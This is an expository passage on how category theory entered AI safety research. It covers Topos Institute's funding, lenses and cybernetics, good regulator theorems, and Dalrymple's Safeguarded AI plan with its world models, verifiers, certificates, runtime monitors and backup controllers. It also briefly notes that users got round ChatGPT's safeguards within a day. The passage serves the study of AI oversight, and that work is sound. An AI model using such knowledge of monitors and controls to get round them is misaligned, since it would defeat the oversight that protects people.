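Russell's argument now proves only that R_A is not a member of A, and therefore that no set contains every set, instead of producing a contradiction. Hirsh's appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorems is weaker. He suggested dropping the assumption that every statement is either true or false and studying the structure of proofs instead, but arithmetic is still incomplete in the resulting constructive logic.

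The thermostat is a fair test of whether the remedy works for a concept from AI safety, because Cartesian frames already provided a structure for control. In a frame, what an agent controls depends on its options and the circumstances it might face. Suppose Ann can turn the dial. If a high setting makes the room warm on any night and a low one leaves it cool, she controls whether the room is warm. Suppose Ben can hold a candle or a piece of ice against the sensor. If the ice always starts the heating and the candle always stops it, he controls whether the heating runs. Both halves of the riddle can be true because they concern different agents and different events.

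The thermostat itself is a harder case. It runs a fixed program, so it has only one option, and an agent with only one option controls nothing in Garrabrant's sense. To say that it controls the temperature, someone has to decide which alternatives count as its options. The paradox is gone, but the user of a frame still has to make that decision, for an AI system as much as for a thermostat.

Unlike safety researchers, set theorists also knew which sets they needed, such as the numbers and the functions between them, and could check that the new rules supplied them. The researcher who wanted truthful AI had come closest to this by offering a collection of cases in which the word made sense, but in Hirsh's retelling, nobody asked what the cases were. He proposed a second summit, "Testing the Right Abstractions", at which people from both fields would apply the new structures and find out whether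 any were suitable.

### After the summit

Topos Institute's page for the 2021 meeting has recordings of the talks but mentions no follow-up meeting. Several participants came together again in Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) places three of the lecturers, Myers, Libkind and Spivak, on a single project there to build an auditable model of the environment in which an AI system will operate. All three had attended the summit as category theorists. The summit's contribution to this later work is hard to judge, because Dalrymple was already discussing category theory and AI safety in the video that participants watched beforehand.

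Until ARIA's programme began, the safety movement's support for Topos came mostly from Tallinn and from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In each of the fund's rounds, several recommenders estimate how valuable further money would be to each applicant, and the donors decide how much to trust each recommender. The fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists $150,000 from Tallinn for Topos. Critch and Habryka were both recommenders in that round, so a small circle of people made these decisions.

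Topos does not appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). Six months later, the fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $151,000 from Tallinn and $144,000 from McCaleb for Topos, both as "conditional support" with no conditions stated. Together with the summit grant, these awards total $497,000. Topos Institute raised $1.6 million in its first year, including $608,574 from foundations. If every award was paid within that year, safety philanthropy provided about four-fifths of the foundation money and three-tenths of the total.

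Later grants to Topos were irregular. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), a copy of an entry in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table, shows $69,000 from Tallinn in the first round of 2023. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists another $213,000 from Tallinn. The fund's recommenders worked in three separate groups that year. The three people on the "Freedom Track" recommended the whole sum, while the six on the Main Track, who recommended $11.78 million in total, allotted Topos nothing. The fund warns that its method favours projects that excite at least one recommender, so a grant does not show that most of them approved.

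Grants to individuals were smaller still. EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) records $30,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for Gietelink Oldenziel to study self-reference with tools that included category theory. Wentworth, who used the theory without being a category theorist, received $30,000 in the same round as the summit grant. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) records another $35,000 for him to test his ideas about abstraction. Neither *May 2021* nor EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020) lists a grant to Topos or to a project described as category theory. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explain in *July 2021* that recipients could by then choose not to have a public report, so the absence of such grants from later lists would be weaker evidence that none were made.

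The list of backers that Topos published in spring 2021 does not include Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Published grants to Topos from the other two funds totalled at least $779,000 between late 2019 and 2024. In August 2024, Baez (2024) described the institute as "largely funded by the US military and a few tech billionaires". A year later, in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), he reported that most of the money for the institute's UK branch came from ARIA.

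## Categorical theories of agents that model their world

Some category theorists were building theories of agents before the summit, with most of their funding coming from outside AI safety. They wanted to describe how a system perceives, acts and learns, and what it means for a system to model its surroundings. Cartesian frames leave all of this out. Several of them knew each other from the 2019 Adjoint School. In *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain*, Smithe (2022) recalls discussing self-maintaining systems there with Spivak, Fong, Myers, Libkind and Bruno Gavranović, and occasionally with Hedges and Dalrymple.

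### The lens

Most of their theories use the same device, the lens. Suppose an inner system gives outputs from a set O and accepts inputs from a set I, while whatever surrounds it works with outputs from a set P and inputs from a set J. Smithe (2024), in *Structured Active Inference*, defines a lens from the inner pair to the outer pair as two functions:

f : O → P and f♯ : O × J → I.

The forward function f turns inner outputs into outer ones. The backward function f♯ turns an outer input into an inner one and can use the inner output to do so.

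A heated room, for example, has its temperature as output and heat as input. A thermostat's sensor and switch form a lens around the room. If a caretaker runs the building from a panel in an office, the panel is a second lens, around the thermostat:

| | Forward: observation | Backward: correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and switch | temperature → "cold" at 20 °C or below, otherwise "fine" | temperature and switch → 2 kW of heat if the switch is on and the room is below 30 °C, otherwise none |
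| Caretaker's panel | reading → lamp lit if "cold" | reading and caretaker's setting → switch on if the reading is "cold" and the setting is "occupied" |

If f and f♯ are the functions of the sensor and switch, and g and g♯ those of the panel, the two lenses compose into one:

forward: o ↦ g(f(o)); backward: (o, k) ↦ f♯(o, g♯(f(o), k)).

When the room is at 17 °C, the reading is "cold" and the lamp lights. If the caretaker's setting is "occupied", the panel turns the switch on and the room gets 2 kW. The backward function uses the temperature twice, once to find the reading that the panel responds to and once to apply the cut-out at 30 °C. The composite is also a lens, so a third lens could go around it, such as one that connects the building to a city's heating network.

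Like a lens, an arrow between Cartesian frames is a pair of functions in opposite directions, but only the lens's backward function can use the forward function's input. This makes lenses suitable for feedback, where the right correction depends on what the system has just done.

### Adding someone who steers

A lens describes a channel for observation and correction, but it doesn't include an agent that makes choices. In *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021), Capucci, Gavranović and two colleagues, all at the University of Strathclyde, added one. They gave optics, a generalised kind of lens, an extra side on which an agent supplies a parameter and receives feedback about it. They call such systems cybernetic, after the mid-century science of control and feedback.

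A layer of a neural network is such a system. If a layer has a single weight w of 3 and receives an input x of 2, its forward function multiplies them to give 6. A returning signal of 1 would mean that the network's error grows by 1 for each unit increase in this output. The backward function would multiply that signal by x to get 2, the feedback for the weight, and by w to get 3, the signal for the previous layer. Composing layers this way reproduces backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight in a network affects its error.

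The rule that changes the weight is a lens too. Its forward function passes the weight along unchanged, and its backward function replaces a weight p that has feedback ∇p with

p − α∇p,

where α is the size of the step. With a step of 0.1 the weight falls from 3 to 2.8. This is gradient descent. Reversing the sign gives gradient ascent, which pushes the error up.

Capucci and colleagues use the pair to describe a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces fake images and a discriminator gives each image a score, meant to be low for realistic ones. Both networks receive the same training signal, but the generator uses gradient descent to lower the fakes' scores, while the discriminator uses gradient ascent to raise them. The networks work against each other only because different rules are attached to their parameters.

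The same separation works in game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If two agents each maximise their own payoff, the only stable outcome is that both defect. Capucci and colleagues keep the game the same but connect both decisions to one agent who maximises the sum of the payoffs, and the solution becomes mutual cooperation.

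In a footnote, they remark that agency belongs to the model of a system, not the system itself. If the players in the example are two copies of one AI program, somebody has to decide whether to draw them as one agent or two, and the predicted outcome depends on that choice. The theory therefore gives no test for whether something is an agent. Once the diagram is fixed, it makes the same predictions as ordinary game theory. Its design rule for neural networks is to compose the layers and derive the gradients from that composition, which engineers' software already does. The theory adds a common account of learners and players.

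### Beliefs that travel backwards

Toby St Clere Smithe came to lenses from neuroscience, as a doctoral student in experimental psychology at Oxford. He was studying predictive coding, a theory in which brain circuits send predictions towards the senses and prediction errors back. At a workshop in 2018 he noticed that predictive coding had the same abstract structure as the games Hedges was studying. In *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics*, Smithe (2021) proved that Bayesian updates compose as lenses do, a central fact behind the resemblance.

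In a Bayesian lens, the forward direction goes from causes to their probable effects. The backward direction takes an observed effect and a prior, the belief held before the observation, and returns an updated belief about the cause. Suppose a window is equally likely to be open or shut. The room is cold with probability 0.9 if the window is open and 0.1 if it is shut. A sensor reads "cold" with probability 0.8 in a cold room and 0.2 in a warm one.

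If the sensor reads "cold", one can reason back in two stages. The room was equally likely to be cold or warm, so the reading raises the probability that it is cold to 0.8. An open window then has probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Skipping the room and calculating directly from the window to the sensor also gives 0.74. Smithe's theorem guarantees that the two methods agree for any chain of such stages. A large system can therefore update its beliefs one part at a time, and each part needs only its own prior and the message from the next part.

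Exact updating usually requires too much computation for a brain or a computer, so most of the thesis concerns approximations. Smithe builds functors from statistical models to predictive coding circuits, and argues that they explain why the wiring of the cortex runs in both directions. Anatomists already knew about this two-way wiring, so it is not a new prediction.

"Structured Active Inference" applies this work to artificial agents. Active inference is a theory, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which an agent perceives and acts so as to reduce the mismatch between what it expects and what it observes. Smithe defines an agent as a generative model, which predicts how observations arise and respond to actions, together with a controller. If S is the set of states in the model, 𝒟S the set of probability distributions over them, O the observations and A the actions, the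 controller consists of two functions:

𝒟S × O → A and 𝒟S × O → 𝒟S.

One component chooses an action from the current belief and observation, and the other updates the belief. When connected, the model and the controller need no outside input, so the agent can run the model forward to predict the results of its own actions.

Smithe objects mainly that the existing theory gives an agent a fixed set of possible actions and observations. He asks how it could model a person who gets on a bicycle or starts to drive a car. He uses polynomial functors, which Spivak had presented at the summit, to let the available actions depend on the agent's current state. A plan then has a type, like a computer program, and software can reject it before it runs if a step would be unavailable when the agent reached it. Smithe also proposes writing goals as logical formulas, allowing an agent to pursue a goal only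 once its safety has been certified, and letting managing agents pass specifications down to the agents below them. He presents this as a step towards safe AI and cites Dalrymple's plans for Safeguarded AI.

Smithe announced these proposals for design rules in 2024 as work in progress, with sketches and no experiment. Checking types would provide only part of the safety he wants. It can reject a plan to change gear on a bicycle that has no gears, but it would accept a plan to ride into a wall, because that plan uses only available actions. To rule that plan out, someone has to write a formula that forbids it, using the language the theory provides.

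### What Conant and Ashby proved

Smithe defines his agents as having a model. Researchers in an older tradition try to show that any system good enough at its job must have one. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove this, and concluded that anyone designing a regulator has to make a model. If they were right, this would matter for AI safety, because a capable AI system would have to contain a model of its surroundings that people might find and inspect.

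The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) gives a precise version. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, making the outcome as predictable as possible. The simplest optimal regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system it regulates, which roughly means that the state of the system determines the state of the regulator.

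The theorem applies to only some good regulators. For example, a regulator might detect whether the weather is cold, mild or hot, and then heat a building, cool it or do nothing. On mild days, heating and doing nothing leave the building equally comfortable. A regulator that tosses a coin between the two on those days does as well as one that always does nothing, but the theorem covers only the second, which is simpler.

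The theorem's definition of a model is also weak. If one action worked in all weather, the simplest regulator would always take that action, and it would still count as a model of the weather. Predictability is also an odd measure of success, since a building held reliably at 50 °C scores as well as one held at 21 °C. The theorem assumes that the regulator knows the full state of the system, which few agents do.

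In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth wrote that the paper introducing the theorem may have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper. The theorem has nevertheless remained popular. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood reports that other works have cited it more than 1,700 times and recommends it to people who care about agent foundations. Alignment writers have also extended it. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, for example, allows the outcome to be partly random.

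### A thermostat with beliefs

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) kept the claim that a good regulator must model the system it regulates, but redefined "model". By their definition, an agent has a model if an observer can assign it beliefs about its environment that update correctly as the agent acts and senses.

Their agent has a set X of internal states, a function r that gives an action for each state, and a function u that gives the next state from the current state and a sensor value. The environment has a set Y of states and a function e that takes a state and an action and returns a new state and a sensor value. At each step the agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent updates its state.

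Someone then chooses a good set G, containing the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set R with these properties:

- R contains at least one combination.
- Whenever the current combination is in R, the next one is too.
- R lies entirely inside G.

Virgo and colleagues mention a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. In a simple version, the thermostat has two states, heating and idle. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is heating and cools by one degree if it is idle. The sensor then reports "cold" at 20 °C or below, "warm" at 24 °C or above, and "between" otherwise. "Cold" puts the thermostat into its heating state, "warm" makes it idle, and "between" changes nothing.

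If the thermostat starts in its heating state at 20 °C, the room warms to 24 °C, cools to 20 °C and repeats the cycle forever. The combinations of thermostat state and room temperature in this cycle form a regulating set: heating at 20, 21, 22 or 23 °C, and idle at 21, 22, 23 or 24 °C.

The beliefs come straight from this set. The belief assigned to a state x is the set of all environment states that appear with x in R:

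ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}.

A thermostat that is heating the room therefore "believes" the temperature is between 20 and 23 °C, and an idle one "believes" it is between 21 and 24 °C. Each belief is a set of possible temperatures, with no probabilities attached.

To be consistent, they must follow from one another as a careful person's would. Such a person would take every temperature she thought possible, work out what the thermostat's action does to it, and discard results that don't fit the sensor's report. She may then forget some of what she knows, so the belief assigned to the new state can be wider than her conclusion, but it cannot leave out anything she still thinks possible. The thermostat passes:

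| State and belief before | Sensor report | Careful conclusion | State and belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| heating, 20–23 °C | between | 21–23 °C | heating, 20–23 °C |
| heating, 20–23 °C | warm | 24 °C | idle, 21–24 °C |
| idle, 21–24 °C | between | 21–23 °C | idle, 21–24 °C |
| idle, 21–24 °C | cold | 20 °C | heating, 20–23 °C |

The theorem is that this always works, and the proof is short because the two descriptions contain the same information. R never leads outside itself, which means that if the agent's belief allows the current environment state, its next belief allows the next environment state, as the consistency condition requires. R is not empty, which means that in at least one agent state the belief allows some environment state. R lies inside G, which means that whenever the agent's belief is true, its goal is met. So an agent regulates successfully exactly when an observer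 can read it as holding consistent beliefs according to which its goal is always met.

The theorem assumes a boundary, a goal and a regulating set, and beyond these only that time moves in steps and nothing is random. Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend it to random systems, which matters because most AI systems face some randomness. The agent does not have to sense everything, and the good set can concern the agent's own condition. An animal that keeps its body temperature steady can therefore be read as having a model of its environment, even though it is regulating itself.

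Their definition counts a thermostat as a good regulator if it succeeds from some starting points, even if it fails from others. For example, if this one starts out idle at 19 °C, the room drops to 18 °C and leaves the good set, but the thermostat still qualifies. The thermostat's beliefs also depend on which regulating set is chosen, and no single choice is the correct one. Under the largest set, a heating thermostat can believe the room is anywhere from 19 to 24 °C, and an idle one anywhere from 20 to 25 °C.

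### The doorstop and the detective

One objection is that the beliefs are in the observer's head. The thermostat follows a rule with two states, and saying what it believes adds nothing to that rule. The theorem also covers things that plainly have no beliefs. Virgo and colleagues themselves give the example of a doorstop, which has one state and holds the door open just by being there. By the theorem, an observer can interpret the doorstop as believing that the world is in one of the states where the door stays open, and this belief never changes because the doorstop never learns anything.

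Virgo and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that treating something as if it had beliefs and goals can be a useful stance. They accept that an observer has to choose what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it is doing it. This is the same boundary problem that embedded agency posed, and the theorem assumes that someone has already solved it. They suggest that one could remove the observer by studying every possible choice of agent, goal and strategy at once, and that category theory would suit that task, though their own proof needs little beyond sets and functions.

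They don't accept every reading, however, because a reading must be consistent with how the system behaves. For example, an observer can't read the heating thermostat as certain that the room is at 20 °C, because one step later the room is at 21 °C and the thermostat is still in the same state.

They reply that the doorstop does have a model, but a trivial one. A detective is at the other extreme, having to update their beliefs with each clue to solve the case. Many systems fall in between, including simple robots from artificial life research that do well with no apparent model. The thermostat is close to the doorstop, since it has two beliefs that mostly overlap.

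This protects the theorem from counterexamples but makes it uninformative. If every successful regulator has a model, we learn nothing from an AI system having one beyond the fact that it succeeds. A safety researcher would want to know how much the system differs from the doorstop, and Virgo and colleagues offer no measure of that. They also reject Conant and Ashby's rule that a designer should build a model first, since someone who needs a doorstop has no reason to do so.

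The environment in the theorem need not be the real one either. If an AI system succeeds in a simulation, an observer can interpret it as modelling the simulation, but the theorem doesn't show whether it models the real world. Virgo and colleagues, who published the work in the proceedings of an artificial life conference held in October 2025, hope it will provide foundations for attempts to extract world models from trained agents. So far it gives a definition that such attempts could use, but no test or prediction.

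### The internal model principle

Control engineers have their own version of the slogan, the internal model principle, which holds that a controller that fully cancels a disturbance must contain a model of whatever produces it. Earlier in 2025, the same four researchers restated one general form of this principle in the language of category theory and separated out its assumptions (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*).

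Suppose the temperature outside a building repeats exactly every 24 hours. The controller uses a thermometer at first, but eventually settles into a timed programme that supplies the right heat each hour without it. Its timer then moves in step with the day, and in this sense the controller contains a model of the weather. If the weather affected the building the same way at any two times 12 hours apart, a timer with only 12 positions would be enough, since one position could represent both 3 a.m. and 3 p.m.

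The principle assumes that the controller reaches its target from any starting point and stays there, and that it stops depending on what it senses once it is on target. Baltieri and colleagues call the second assumption strong and say that many control methods violate it, especially where there is noise and the target has some margin. The thermostat violates it because it must continue reading its sensor to keep the temperature between 19 and 25 °C.

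From these assumptions they prove that the settled controller models the whole system, including the building and itself. This is less of a solution to one problem of embedded agency than it sounds, because the model is just the controller's own state, which is naturally a summary of the larger state that includes it. The usual conclusion, that the controller models the weather, also requires assuming that each state of the weather occurs with exactly one state of everything else. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in practice.

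Baltieri and colleagues' main result is that whenever a controller has a model in the engineers' sense, an observer can also read it as a Bayesian reasoner whose beliefs only rule possibilities in or out. For example, a 12-position timer at 3 can be read as believing that it is 3 a.m. or 3 p.m. But this reasoner never learns from observation, and its beliefs in different states never overlap, whereas the thermostat's do. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the engineers' notion of a model is too narrow, and their later good regulator theorem drops the assumptions that narrowed it.

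Engineers use the principle as a design rule. To cancel a regular disturbance, they build in something that generates the same pattern. The categorical version shows that this rule does not apply to AI systems that keep responding to new information, as most useful ones do.

### Who paid

The acknowledgements of these works give no amounts, but they show how varied the sources of money were:

| Work | Support | Paid for as AI safety? |
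|---|---|---|
| Categorical cybernetics (2021) | No funder named; all four authors at the University of Strathclyde | No |
| Smithe's thesis (2022) | Foundational Questions Institute, through the Topos Institute | No |
| "Structured Active Inference" (2024) | VERSES | Not labelled as such, though safety is one of the paper's aims |
| Internal model principle and good regulator theorem (2025) | John Templeton Foundation for Virgo and Biehl; Japan's Moonshot research programme for Baltieri; ARIA for Capucci | ARIA's share only |

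VERSES, whose chief scientist is Friston, develops software based on active inference. *Category Theorists in AI* reports that the company had hired Smithe and another category theorist, Marco Perin, to work on compositional tools for approximate Bayesian inference. Smithe wrote in a comment there that his research began during his doctorate, continued on a grant from the Foundational Questions Institute and was by then funded by VERSES. He added that he now considered himself to be on the industrial side.

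The only money in the table that clearly came from an AI safety programme supported Capucci, one of the four people who wrote the 2025 papers. Its connection to the papers is loose, because his project for ARIA was to develop a logical framework relating different languages for specifying how systems should behave. Safety money from the Long-Term Future Fund supported work on the good regulator theorem more directly, by paying for the agent foundations fellowship on which Harwood wrote his explanation of Conant and Ashby's original result, which he presents as a fairly simple piece of mathematics.

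## How category theory entered a plan for AI with safety guarantees

David Dalrymple wrote the plan that Smithe cited, which would let AI systems act only after someone has proved them safe enough. He published it in stages from late 2022 to May 2024, often under the name davidad. A proof that an AI system is safe needs an exact description of its surroundings, and Dalrymple came to think that category theory was the best way to write that description. Category theory first appears in the plan in a footnote.

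### From a footnote to a research programme

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, asked how to build an AI system that would help end the period of acute danger from AI without creating worse dangers of its own. His answer separates jobs that developers often give to a single network: learning how the world works and what people want from it, making plans, and acting in real time. His precedent was MuZero, a game-playing program with its own world model, which he thought could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go.

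The plan requires AI to produce a world model that is accurate enough to matter and that people understand as well as they understand existing science. People must also be able to identify features of the model's possible futures such that keeping every feature near zero makes an existential catastrophe unlikely. Finally, developers must become able to prove that a trained system stays within those limits, and soon enough that they prefer this method. davidad found all of this plausible. If any of it was false, he expected people to find out before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. One reader called the plan "far too ambitious" and suggested starting with simulated worlds much simpler than ours, and the person who replied agreed.

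The footnote concerns cases where nobody knows the exact probabilities. A forecaster may only be able to say that the probability of the wind dropping tonight is between 1% and 3%. davidad represents this kind of uncertainty, called Knightian uncertainty, with a convex set of probability distributions, which contains every mixture of any two distributions in it. Several mathematicians had separately developed versions of this idea. davidad credited category theory with identifying what these versions had in common and linking it to existing methods for checking software.

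By June 2023 category theory had become central to the plan. *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* (davidad and Lynch, 2023), published by the Topos Institute, lists the difficulties that a model of a complicated system often has to handle at once. One of its examples is deciding when to switch power stations on and off and when to charge large batteries. A model for this has to combine voltages that vary continuously, switches that are either open or closed, random weather, and other people's decisions, which may have no known probabilities. The grid is also an open system, because it depends on things outside the model.

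Scientists have separate modelling languages for these difficulties. The best model of a large system often exists only as a program, and davidad and Lynch doubted that anyone could have much confidence in 100,000 lines of Python with no exact mathematical meaning. They wanted category theory to provide an exact statement of the full model, even an unsolvable one, so that people could check faster approximations against it. They did not expect it to solve the equations of such systems, which mathematical physicists had worked on for generations.

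*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis for ARIA's programme, first appeared in February and turned the plan into a workflow. In May, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) described a wider family of similar plans. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. They argue that testing can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. For example, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

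### Balancing a grid, step by step

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives grid balancing as a possible application, and it shows well how the workflow would run. The operator has to keep supply equal to demand at every moment. The example here is an imaginary small island with a wind farm, a factory and a battery, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

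Engineers and forecasters first write a world model. AI systems help by extracting data from spreadsheets and technical drawings and by proposing changes, and people review every change, as programmers review one another's code. Suppose the finished model contains two uncertainties about tonight. The wind may drop, with a probability between 1% and 3%, leaving the island 20 megawatt-hours (MWh) short. The factory may also run a night shift, which would use another 10 MWh, and nobody can give a probability for that.

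Residents, the regulator and the grid company then agree on a specification, which in this example is that the probability of a blackout tonight must be at most 1%. Real specifications would be harder to write. A sample specification in the thesis requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that someone comes to harm who would have been fine if the AI controller had done nothing. This rightly avoids blaming the controller when a storm brings down a power line. But if a grid controller did nothing, the whole island would soon black out, so hardly any harm would count against the AI. Someone has to choose a better comparison, such as how operators run the grid today. Dalrymple and colleagues later sketched a definition of harm with an explicit default for each context, but admitted that using it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

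Next, an AI system produces a controller. On the island, the controller decides only how much energy to keep in the battery:

| Energy in reserve | What causes a blackout | Probability, if the wind drops with probability 2% and the factory runs with probability 50% | Highest probability the world model allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MWh | wind drops or factory runs | 51% | 100% |
| 10 MWh | wind drops | 2% | 3% |
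| 20 MWh | wind drops and factory runs | 1% | 3% |
| 30 MWh | nothing in the model | 0% | 0% |

If the probabilities are exact and the two events are independent, as in the third column, 20 MWh would be enough. The last column shows the worst case in the world model, in which the factory is certain to run and the wind drops with probability 3%, so only 30 MWh meets the specification. If training had produced a controller that keeps 20 MWh, the verifier could return the case in which it fails, and developers could add that case to the training data.

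The guarantee therefore has this form:

P(blackout in conditions C) ≤ p, for every C in I.

Here C is one set of conditions in which the controller might have to work, and I contains all the conditions that the model treats as plausible. Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general version. If S is the set of states of the world, A the actions and O the observations, a world model is a function

m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)).

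For each state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. If every set has just one member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of controller and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the number lies in a permitted range, which is 0 to 0.01 in the island example.

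The AI system also has to supply a certificate that a simple program can check. On the island, this could list the shortfall for each of the four combinations of wind and factory. The checker adds up the figures, confirms that none exceeds 30 MWh, and accepts the controller. For a real grid, the certificate might have to cover infinitely many states and could be very hard to find. Checking it should be far easier, and Dalrymple and colleagues think a few hundred lines of human-written code would be enough. Nobody would have to trust the AI system that produced the certificate, or even understand the controller.

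While the controller runs, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model. If the wind farm falls 25 MWh short one evening, the model was wrong and the guarantee no longer applies. A backup controller then takes over. It can't just switch the grid off, so it might start diesel generators and disconnect customers who have agreed to this in return for lower bills. In one design in the thesis, before every action, the verifier checks that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If it can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over immediately, from a state the previous check showed to be recoverable.

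### Grades of guarantee

The island is simple enough for a complete proof. For harder cases, Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| | Scale | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | no model, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
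| Specification | 0–7 | human judges' intuitions (1) | formal logic in which neural networks interpret some of the terms (4) | everything people might want, in every context (7) |
| Verifier | 0–10 | improvised tests (1) | automated attacks that use the system's internal states (5) | a proof short enough for people to read and check (10) |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, one can stop the search for failures at any time and know how much remains unexplored. At level 9, the verifier bounds the probability of failure, and the bound is certain to be correct relative to the model. One system can mix grades, for example by using a very rigorous model of a power grid's sensors and a looser one of its customers.

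A higher verifier grade does nothing to correct a mistaken world model. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple calculation for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property that is certain in the model for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000 per hour, the result is still 99.8% over a day but falls to 42% over a year of 8,760 hours. The true figure could be much better, because an error in the model need not cause a blackout and the monitor may catch it. Even so, a proof that the probability of harm over a year is below 1 in 10,000 means little unless the model is far more reliable than this one.

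### What category theory was for

Most of the workflow needs no category theory. In the thesis, controllers are trained by machine learning and specifications are chosen through public deliberation. The thesis assigns category theory to TA1.1, the programme's theory strand, which was to work out the mathematics of models, specifications and certificates, and of changes to them.

One task was to make models from different fields fit together. On the island, an electrical engineer might describe voltages with differential equations, while a forecaster describes the wind as a random process. The thesis also proposes connecting whole subjects. A lockdown changes when people use electricity, so a model of an epidemic may have to connect to a model of the grid. An appendix lists about twenty modeling languages to unify, from differential equations and Petri nets to probabilistic programs, which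 for Dalrymple include large language models. He wanted a framework to which people and AI systems could keep adding new kinds of things, because he thought no list fixed by experts could be complete.

Models also have to fit together across levels of detail. For example, the island's model might treat a village of 500 homes as a single load of between 0.3 and 0.8 megawatts. Dalrymple and colleagues call a coarse model like this a sound abstraction if it allows everything that can happen in the detailed one. It may also allow more, so they do not require the exact agreement that Wentworth asked of a faithful summary. If the village's load always stays within the predicted range, a bound on the risk of blackout in the coarse model also holds in the detailed one. Category theorists already called this relation between models an oplax coalgebra morphism.

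Another task was version control. If an engineer corrects the battery's capacity, everyone needs to know which certificates relied on the old figure. davidad had already proposed a system in his 2022 post to record every edit, who had reviewed it, and where reviewers agreed to disagree.

The checker, too, needed a language in which an AI system could combine many methods of proof. At the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, participants asked whether they could use category theory to combine proofs about a system's components into a proof that the whole system is safe. Such proofs were a large part of the expected benefit of a compositional method, but nobody yet knew how to construct them in this setting.

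### Would another formal language do?

davidad and Lynch claimed that only category theory had "sufficient maturity and breadth" to have a chance of integrating all this. Their article does not compare it with any alternative, and they did not yet know which categorical structure they needed. It might be monoidal categories, they wrote, or "pseudo lax virtual triple categories (whatever that is)". They did have a test for a good answer. It should fit a framework by Myers that asks, for any type of system, what a system is, how to compare two of them and how to compose them. They conjectured that one such structure could cover both systems that drift and jump at random and the causal models that people use to predict the effects of actions.

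Eleven months later, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, category theory again appears in a footnote, which defines sound abstraction. Dalrymple and colleagues name probabilistic programming languages as one suitable choice for writing world models. In such a language, a model is a program that can make random choices. Engineers have used one called Scenic to model traffic for self-driving cars. Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's seventeen co-authors, favours Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs that can express all of mathematics. He also wants car makers to provide machine-checkable certificates based on formal models at every level, from software to society. His argument does not use category theory.

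Guaranteed safe AI therefore needs a formal language with an exact meaning, but that language need not come from category theory. For a single grid, a good probabilistic language may be enough. The argument for category theory is that models written in different languages have to be translated before they can be connected. davidad and Lynch wanted to keep specialised languages, because some theorems about smooth systems fail for systems that jump. A modeller would translate a smooth model into a more general language only when connecting it to something that isn't smooth. Someone then has to show that the translation preserves composition, which makes it a functor even if it isn't described in those terms. A model that covers more fields needs more of these translations, so category theory is more useful for the planet-wide ambitions of 2022 than for the modest applications that would come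 first.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that a proof about a model is not a proof about the world. Engineers had guarantees that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson also argued that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules to reason from, and that a proof would require impossibly detailed data about the state of the world.

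Nora Ammann, who helped coordinate the 2024 paper, accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) that the model has to be sound but need not be exact. One can know that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without knowing what it will be, and such claims do not require complete data. One of her other examples shows that a rough model can be useful, but not that people can prove a model sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat, and the robot learned to beat most people. As Ammann notes, nobody had certified how large the simulation's error could be.

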